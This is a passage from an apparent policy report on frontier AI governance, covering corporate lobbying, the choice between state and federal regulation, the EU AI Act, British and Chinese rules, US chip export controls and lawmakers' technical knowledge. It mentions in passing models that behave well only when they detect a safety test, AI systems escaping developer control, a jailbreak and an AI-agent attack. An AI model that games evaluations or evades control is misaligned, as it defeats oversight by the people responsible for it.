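The interviews are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of how often they succeed. A count of 15 means the subject came up in 15 conversations, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. The sample was not random and included no one then working at an AI developer. Developers' staff might have described the same meetings as useful technical advice. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel, but the interviews took place in early 2024, well before AI companies and their investors put large sums into super PACs. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

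### Evidence, and arguments about evidence

People who call for "evidence-based" AI policy may have interests to protect, even though the phrase sounds neutral. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined one such call, an article by 17 researchers, and found that five of them had for-profit ties that the article did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI companies. The article's arguments may still be sound, but its readers could not take those ties into account.

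Some fear that companies will swamp officials with technical material that nobody else has the resources to check, which scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in the written public comments that US agencies invite when they plan a rule or want information. The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related requests from 10 federal agencies, and had 2,664 left after removing very short comments, mass mailings and unusable files. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked its accuracy against comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

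Businesses cited fewer sources than almost everyone else. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often. Companies may therefore be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

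About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, but this share did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Of businesses' citations to their own research, 64% were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues present it as a lead for further study.

These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research through public comments, but they are weaker evidence about companies' influence as a whole. A developer can describe an unpublished safety test without citing anything, and that description may influence an official more than ten journal articles would. The business group also includes many companies that don't build AI models, and a company with good access to officials has less need to submit public comments. Tran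 and colleagues nevertheless see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and the little evidence companies include in their own submissions.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a different criticism, of how companies use safety work itself. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described two ways to reduce the burden of a law. One is to design a product to avoid the law, as the makers of file-sharing software tried to do with copyright, and the other is to get the law changed. Yew and Judge argue that safety research can help with the second. In their account, a company first presents its tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support a voluntary policy, then describes the science of testing as too young to support a binding law. Officials fund more research and wait, and the voluntary policy stays in place.

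In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047, California's proposed AI safety law, that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI told a US agency that the science of AI risk evaluation was "nascent" and that it wanted government to help develop it. Companies have also sought exemptions for open-source software. In 2021 Google asked the EU to keep such software out of the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final law exempts it, with exceptions. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047.

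Yew and Judge make a conceptual argument illustrated with examples, and they don't measure how many lawmakers changed their minds. Nor do they claim that safety research is ineffective or that the companies' stated reasons are false. Their argument also doesn't easily account for the possibility that the companies were right. If tests of dangerous capabilities are unreliable, a law requiring today's tests would be a bad one. A company's later actions are more revealing, because "too early" should eventually stop being a reason for delay. For Anthropic it did, at least for a narrower and less demanding California law, SB 53, which the company endorsed in September 2025.

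Many companies don't use the language of safety at all. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, mapped the arguments that accompany industry influence. The dominant ones were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*.

### What five companies asked for, 2023 to mid-2026

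The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies but trains no frontier models. It includes promises companies made about their own conduct as well as what they wanted from governments.

| Date | Company | What it asked for or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license the most capable models |
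| June 2023 | OpenAI | TIME magazine reported that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's draft AI Act |
| December 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz | Promised to fund candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided" regulation, a statement that Wei and colleagues also discuss |
| Summer 2024 | All five | Anthropic sought changes to California's SB 1047, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs; the other four opposed the bill |
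| March 2025 | OpenAI | Offered to work with the US government in return for regulatory relief, according to Exame |
| March 2025 | Google | Asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Amodei publicly opposed a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws |
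| July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | The first three agreed to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI; Meta refused |
| August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that generally opposes AI regulation |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans |
| By November 2025 | Meta | Had set up two super PACs to support candidates friendly to AI |
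| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate |

OpenAI reversed its position on licensing in two years. The reasons may have been innocent. Altman may have decided that a licensing agency would be too slow, and the president who took office in 2025 was much less interested in regulation. But the change also suited OpenAI, whose business had grown enormously in the meantime. In September 2026 OpenAI was again asking for mandatory national rules.

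Anthropic has supported state laws more consistently, but its February 2026 decision deserves the same suspicion. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The two-company game shows why a company might do this, which is a good argument for a law. But any company could have made the same argument about any voluntary promise, and Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made this promise in 2023.

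Google has asked for exemptions and for federal law to take precedence, while accepting the EU's code. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have changed their positions least. Both have openly opposed most new rules and spent money opposing them. Andreessen Horowitz's interests differ from the others' because many of the companies it owns shares in are small and could find compliance expensive.

PYMNTS reports that federal rules on releasing new models were among the main subjects of AI lobbying by the summer of 2026, after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June. Any developer would naturally be interested in those rules, so its interest is weak evidence about whether it wants them to be strict.

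### Why the choice of venue matters

A company can support regulation in Washington in order to get rid of it in the states. Suppose that five states each pass a safety law and that complying with each one costs a developer $20 million a year, or $100 million in all. Congress is considering a federal law that would cost the developer $60 million a year. What the developer should want depends on the clause about state laws:

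- If the federal law overrides the state laws, the developer pays $60 million and saves $40 million a year.
- If the state laws survive, it could pay up to $160 million, though less if the same paperwork satisfies several of them.
- If Congress overrides the state laws and puts nothing in their place, it pays nothing and saves the full $100 million.

The developer could campaign for the first version and against the second, although both contain the same federal duties. A company's support for "federal rules" therefore means little unless the company also says whether those rules should preempt state law. But a company that prefers federal rules does not necessarily want weak ones. The federal law in this example costs the developer three times as much as any single state law and may well be stricter, yet the developer still gains from having only one set of requirements.

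AI companies have tried and failed to persuade Congress to prohibit state regulation, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. OpenAI argued against SB 1047 in 2024 partly on the ground that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government, though Congress had no comparable bill near passage. Opposing state laws while waiting for a federal one can have much the same effect as prohibiting them, because companies then face no law until Congress acts.

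OpenAI has tried to influence state and federal rules at the same time. Lehane, its chief lobbyist, calls the industry's turn to state legislation "reverse federalism", while its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund the super PAC campaign for a national framework that would override state rules. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen a state law that it once fought. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that these positions are consistent if OpenAI's concern is who writes the rules. That is plausible, but OpenAI might also have asked for a tougher California law because it had become more worried about safety.

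Companies may also want to avoid the courts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to submit to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, with safeguards against lowering their standards to do so. The scheme might well make developers more careful, but a company's support for it would be weak evidence that the company is willing to bear costs, because protection from lawsuits could be worth far more than the price of certification. Dickinson would rather leave most disputes to ordinary courts and general law, which place no special burden on companies and give them no special protection.

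### Three tests of sincerity

A company can call for regulation in general terms without giving anything up, so it is more useful to check whether it supports specific legislative text, accepts burdens on itself and spends its money in line with its statements.

Supporting a specific text matters because definitions and exemptions determine what a law does, and a company that has endorsed them cannot easily object to them later. Anthropic did this with SB 53 and its own draft bill. OpenAI's request to California also counts, although it came late. Google's clearest commitment listed above is the EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal never became a bill that OpenAI campaigned for. The test hardly applies to Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, since neither claims to want strict rules.

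Costs are harder to judge. Anthropic already published safety plans when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little new of it. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said a common motive for large companies is to write their existing practices into law, which adds little to their own spending and forces rivals to catch up. A company's costs therefore need to be compared with its competitors' costs. A rule that costs one developer $50 million and its rivals $100 million each could give that developer a commercial advantage. Anthropic's opposition to broad preemption and to weaker liability is better evidence that it will accept costs than its support for SB 53, because both positions expose it to costs that it could have lobbied to avoid. Dropping its promise to pause is evidence against that willingness. OpenAI's request for regulatory relief in 2025 is clear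 evidence that it wanted to avoid costs, while its signature on the EU code is modest evidence that it will accept them.

The companies differ more clearly in their spending. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have funded causes that match their stated positions. So has Anthropic, which in February 2026 gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is several times what Anthropic has spent on federal lobbying this year. The gap between stated position and spending is largest at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, which backs opponents of AI regulation and by November 2025 had raised over $100 million, according to Lau and colleagues. Brockman's donations are his own and not the company's, but politicians are unlikely to give that distinction much weight.

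A company's lobbying is harder to assess when it also pays membership fees to a trade association. Google and Meta are both members of CCIA, which wants a single national standard in place of state laws. Lobbying filings would be more useful if filers had to state their position on each bill, though most of the experts Wei and colleagues spoke to doubted that transparency alone would do much to limit industry influence.

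The FRONTIER Act now makes it possible to apply all three tests at once. Trahan's outline would leave stricter state laws in force, so a developer that endorsed and lobbied for her version would give up the savings that make a federal law attractive.

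## The case that governments will lead

Companies can ask for safety rules, but only a government can make them compulsory. A state can demand a developer's records, fine the company, keep its product off the market and send people to prison, and its rules also bind competitors that made no voluntary commitment. In the two-company game, both companies slowed down only under threat of a large fine, which neither a trade association nor voters can impose.

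Officials also have their own reasons to act. A model that finds security flaws could help a foreign intelligence service break into banks and power stations, the kind of attack security agencies exist to prevent. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws. The announcement helped persuade the White House, which had tried to minimise AI regulation, to back some safety measures, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). This led to the June order on testing models before release. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are powerful enough to qualify under the order.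 It uses a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

The strongest evidence for this argument is the timing. Trump signed the order more than a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three months before OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and five months before the elections. The longer histories of policy in the European Union, Britain, China and the United States support the argument less clearly, because in each, some of the resistance came from inside government.

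### Brussels against Paris, Berlin and Rome

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by use, banning a few uses and placing requirements on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, so a model with many uses had no obvious place in it. The Future of Life Institute and other groups pointed out the gap, and national governments began to address it in the Council, where EU ministers negotiate. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, drafted a clause that mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt them. In May 2022 France, then in the chair, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to them. The Council agreed on a version of this on 6 December 2022. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT only six days earlier, too late to have had much influence on the text.

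ChatGPT had more effect on the European Parliament. In June 2023 its members voted for separate duties on "foundation models", the large models that other companies build products on. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and those making generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

The Parliament and the Council then had to agree on a single text, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly prevented a deal. The three governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the models themselves to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, helped with its lobbying. France had proposed rules for general-purpose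 AI almost a year before Mistral existed, but opposed them seven months after the company started. The 2023 rules were also stricter than the ones France had proposed, so Mistral may not be the whole explanation for the change.

The Parliament's negotiators held out, and in December 2023 the two sides agreed on the present rules. Providers of all general-purpose models have basic duties, and providers of models that pose systemic risk have heavier ones, which include protecting those models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted.

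The EU is the best evidence that governments can lead. Its institutions wrote binding rules for frontier models over the objections of developers and the governments of the EU's three largest economies, and no election depended on the rules. But those governments were partly speaking for companies, and they nearly won.

### Britain's institute without a law

Britain moved faster on testing than on law. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on advanced AI with £100 million of initial funding. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into what is now the AI Security Institute, one of the first state bodies set up to test frontier models. The initiative came largely from Sunak and his advisers, though he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that May. Hardly anybody resisted. Testing by consent places little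 burden on developers, and it may find faults that they would like to know about.

Sunak did not want to hurry into legislation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The Labour Party went further in its 2024 manifesto, promising "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After it won the election, the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, included a softer version of the promise. Two and a half years after the manifesto, the government has not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration.

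In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on advanced AI in Parliament, but it was drafted by the campaign group ControlAI rather than the government, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would make it a crime to develop AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overriding or evading human authorities, and would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

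The British government has published no frontier AI bill, so no company has had to defeat one in public. Companies may have argued against one in private, but the reported concern about Washington would be enough to explain a delay. Britain has few frontier developers of its own and wants American ones to invest there, so it has less to gain than the United States from the power to compel them.

### What China requires

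China already has something close to the pre-release approval that American politicians debate. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a February 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the service's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable.

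Most of what the standard counts as unacceptable has little to do with frontier safety. Its first category is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes encouraging people to overthrow the state, and others cover discrimination and infringements of privacy or copyright. According to the introduction, companies should pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but the standard sets no pass mark for any of these. The 2023 rules also leave out models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they would not cover an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

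The regulator began this policy, which met resistance even in a one-party state. Its April 2023 draft covered research and development as well as public services, and made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. Chinese companies and academics objected, as did officials who worried about falling behind the United States. The final version, three months later, exempted research and required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. China's government can compel developers quickly, and so far it has used this power mainly to control political speech, the danger it has feared longest.

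### American chips and American models

In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China without a licence. Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Security officials began the policy without any chipmaker asking for it, at a time when few voters had heard of the products it covered.

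Nvidia first responded by redesigning its chips. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing power with a very fast connection to other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with a slower connection, the A800. A year later the government dropped the connection test and based the limit on computing power, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under it.

Nvidia gained more from lobbying than from engineering. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, though none had shipped. Nvidia also led a campaign, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from the 2025 defence bill. The act would have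 given American customers priority in buying advanced chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting it, a figure that cannot be confirmed from lobbying filings.

Congress kept trying. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other bills to this year's defence package:

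- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. A version that lawmakers circulated in November would have made the ban permanent. The act would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips in foreign data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, so that buyers could not quietly pass them on to China.
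- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. US officials would negotiate with allies first, then apply the controls abroad regardless. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so that companies would need permission instead.

The package had not passed by 4 December, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

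The administration is divided. On 16 November it announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. But Trump reportedly put off tougher limits before meeting Xi Jinping, China's leader, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained of delays at the Commerce Department, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump also suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the best.

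Opponents say the controls help the competitors they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with chips, citing Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite example is a fair warning, but the Huawei figure is weaker evidence because China was trying to replace American chips well before 2022 and would probably have continued without the controls.

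Chip controls limit who can train a frontier model, but they place no safety duty on American developers. In June 2026 the government applied export controls to American models too, in an order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had seen exposed only minor, already known flaws, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new release. It obeyed the order, and repeated that it wanted a law giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and open process.

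The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with it on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No promise or petition had made frontier developers act so fast. But the government issued the order after Amazon and other companies warned that people could misuse the models, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), so even in this case officials relied on industry to alert them to the risk.

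### Governments in the race

The main objection to expecting governments to lead is that they want to win the AI race as much as the companies do. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's call to slow down, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The day before, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Both statements appear in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The administration had used the same argument in December 2025, when Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

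Competition with China also weakened the June order. Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May, but cancelled after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected overnight, saying he did not want to obstruct America's lead over China. That version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials who feared cyberattacks and others who feared regulation. The final text also rules out using the review as the basis for compulsory licensing.

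The White House accord of 29 September followed the same pattern, because its promises on safety teams, auditors and oversight are all voluntary. Two of the six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had called for compulsory measures earlier that month, so in this case they wanted stricter rules than the government would impose.

An official in a race with another country has to weigh the benefit of safety testing against the risk of falling behind. Suppose that losing the lead would cost a country $1 trillion, a catastrophic accident would cost it $10 trillion, and a three-month delay for testing would raise the chance of losing the lead by 5 percentage points. The delay then has an expected cost of $50 billion. If the tests make an accident 1 percentage point less likely, they are worth $100 billion and the official should accept the delay. If they make it only 0.2 points less likely, they are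 worth $20 billion and the official should refuse. Nobody knows how much testing would reduce the chance of an accident, and much of the disagreement about regulation and China is about that number.

The race isn't a reason to oppose every measure, though. Protecting a model from theft makes both losing the lead and misuse less likely, so even an official who cares only about winning should want it. A delay that China also accepts costs far less than $50 billion, because neither side falls behind. If the chance of losing the lead rose by only 1 percentage point, the cost would be $10 billion, and even the weaker tests would be worth having.

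### Whether rivalry can lead to control

The Cold War offers some support for the view that rival governments can act on safety while they compete. From 1962 the United States fitted electronic locks to nuclear weapons so that nobody could fire them without authority, and a year later it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. None of them had stopped competing, but each had reason to fear an accident or an unauthorised launch, including one on the other side.

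The United States and China have taken a few steps in this direction. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release and keeping humans in charge, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings, which matters because a government that sees an AI-driven cyberattack may not know whether its rival ordered it or lost control of a system.

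Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). If Bessent described it accurately, this understanding is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi also called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Trump told the wider summit that AI was almost entirely good but needed care, and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

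Rivalry has therefore led American officials to act most forcefully on what foreigners could obtain or do, such as buying chips, using Mythos or launching cyberattacks. They have been much more reluctant to make an American developer slow down or prove that it can control its own models. The EU has gone furthest in regulating developers directly, but it started from consumer safety and a common market, and rivalry came up in its negotiations mainly as an argument for weaker rules. In China, too, fear of falling behind helped to loosen the 2023 draft.

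This gap matters most for loss of control, because a developer could cause a disaster without any foreigner touching its model. The incident channel addresses that danger more directly than chip controls do, but a government can only share incidents it knows about. No US federal law requires a frontier developer to report that a model has escaped its control, so the US government may be able to warn China only if the company has chosen to report the escape.

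## How well officials understand frontier AI

Officials who want to act on frontier AI may not know enough to do it well. Legislators are mostly generalists, and voters seldom choose them for their technical skill. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that the US system makes this problem worse. Congress has to write the laws itself, while in parliamentary systems civil servants develop more of the policy.

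Members of Congress have little time to learn about frontier AI. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress receives more than 81 million emails, calls and other communications a year while its staff shrinks. That is more than 400 a day for each of the 535 members. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, released a draft AI law of nearly 270 pages, and most congressional offices probably have nobody who could check its technical definitions.

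Many of the people who could check the AI companies work for them, for salaries and shares that Congress cannot match. Nvidia has many chip experts, as Hammond points out, but it also has a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Company-sponsored briefings fill the gap in officials' knowledge, which is one way information capture could happen. On this argument, officials who cannot judge the subject themselves will follow whoever explains it to them, usually a company.

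### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own technology experts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972 and which opened two years later. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. In 1995 the new Republican majority, led by House Speaker Newt Gingrich, stopped funding it as part of a drive for smaller government.

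In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Moran, who works for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million. That is roughly twice what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in 2025, but a tiny share of the federal budget.

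Congress has replaced part of what it lost. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kosar calls it "better than nothing", but says Congress could expand its support agencies and their budgets as much as it liked and doesn't seem to want to. Voters tend to think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians will argue for more. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the OTA just by funding it.

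A new OTA would not necessarily lead to new laws, though. Germany kept its equivalent, which gave parliament a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched. Later that year, the German government still opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act.

### Ignorance and disagreement

The argument that officials fail to act on frontier AI because they don't understand it tends to treat several different reasons for inaction as one. For example, a model may behave well in a safety test because it has detected the test. An official may never have heard of this possibility, or may know about it but be unable to tell whether a particular developer's results are reliable. Another official may understand the problem and think that delaying the model would do more harm than releasing it.

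A half-hour briefing can tell officials that the problem exists, but to judge a developer's results they need advisers who understand the tests and have access to the model. More information may not change the minds of officials who have weighed the risk and disagree with campaigners. Campaigners are prone to mistaking this disagreement for ignorance, because ignorance suggests that one more meeting would be enough.

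Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, so he can follow the technical argument better than almost anyone in Congress. He still wants federal law to override state rules that many safety groups support. He and those groups disagree about how to regulate, and more technical knowledge would not settle that disagreement.

Nearly all members of Congress must be at least vaguely aware that serious people worry about frontier AI, after the attack on Hugging Face and a briefing from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Legislative staff are also using AI more, with the share rising from 20% in 2024 to 44% in 2025 in a survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures, according to the newsletter *A State of the Art Welcome*. But drafting letters with a chatbot teaches them very little about whether its developer could control a much more capable model.

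### What officials said about themselves

The largest surveys are now better evidence of past opinion than of current opinion. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed random samples of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships. They received 524 complete responses in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in mid-2023. Across both years, just over half of the officials said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while 30% said they did.

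Officials wanted AI to be regulated even though they felt uninformed about it. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. Across both years, 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Officials were least certain about AI's effect on international conflict, with 26% answering "don't know", though experts would also struggle to answer that question.

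These officials do not write federal law, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face AI decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study the subject. They also rated their own knowledge, and such ratings can differ considerably from what people know. Hatz and colleagues did not ask how well informed the officials felt about other technical subjects, and a county commissioner might feel just as unready to make decisions about vaccines or bridge design.

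*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of state legislators from late 2021 and early 2022, in which 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Only 129 offices replied, about 2% of those invited, and people with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer. Support for increasing government's capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, so governments may lack AI experts partly because some legislators oppose expanding that expertise on principle.

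The two parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on specific problems. Democrats and Republicans on average both ranked academics and think tanks second among seven groups as sources of advice on AI's ethical and social effects. Jacobson and colleagues also compared two Colorado bills. In 2021 no academic testified on a bill about AI in insurance pricing, and it passed on a party-line vote. A year later six academics supported a bill restricting facial recognition, and it won some Republican votes. The bills differed in other ways, including which industries they affected, so the academics may have made less difference than the comparison suggests.

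### What senators heard, and what they repeated

The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 offer a more direct view of how officials learn. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on the oversight of AI held by a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted short passages by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators shared:

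- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies are building technology that advances American values, and heavy regulation would help China.

Some of the caveats were lost between hearings. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the first hearing that his company's tools might "one day" help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". People who cannot check a claim may well remember it without its caveats.

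The evidence that senators got these beliefs from industry is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, in September, so Booker can't have gotten it from Dally's testimony. Leach also describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen, although 21 people testified. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed a public call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

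Senators heard the case for slowing down, and some rejected it. Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach takes this to mean that Blumenthal had accepted the industry's view of AI as inevitable, but he may have doubted only that anyone could enforce a pause. Blumenthal was prepared to regulate. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the most capable models.

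Leach mainly complains that talk of future benefits distracted senators from present harms such as discrimination, scams and energy use. People who worry about losing control of AI would have wanted senators to ask different questions. Both could be right that the hearings taught senators too little, even though they disagree about what senators should have learned.

### Briefing parliamentarians one at a time

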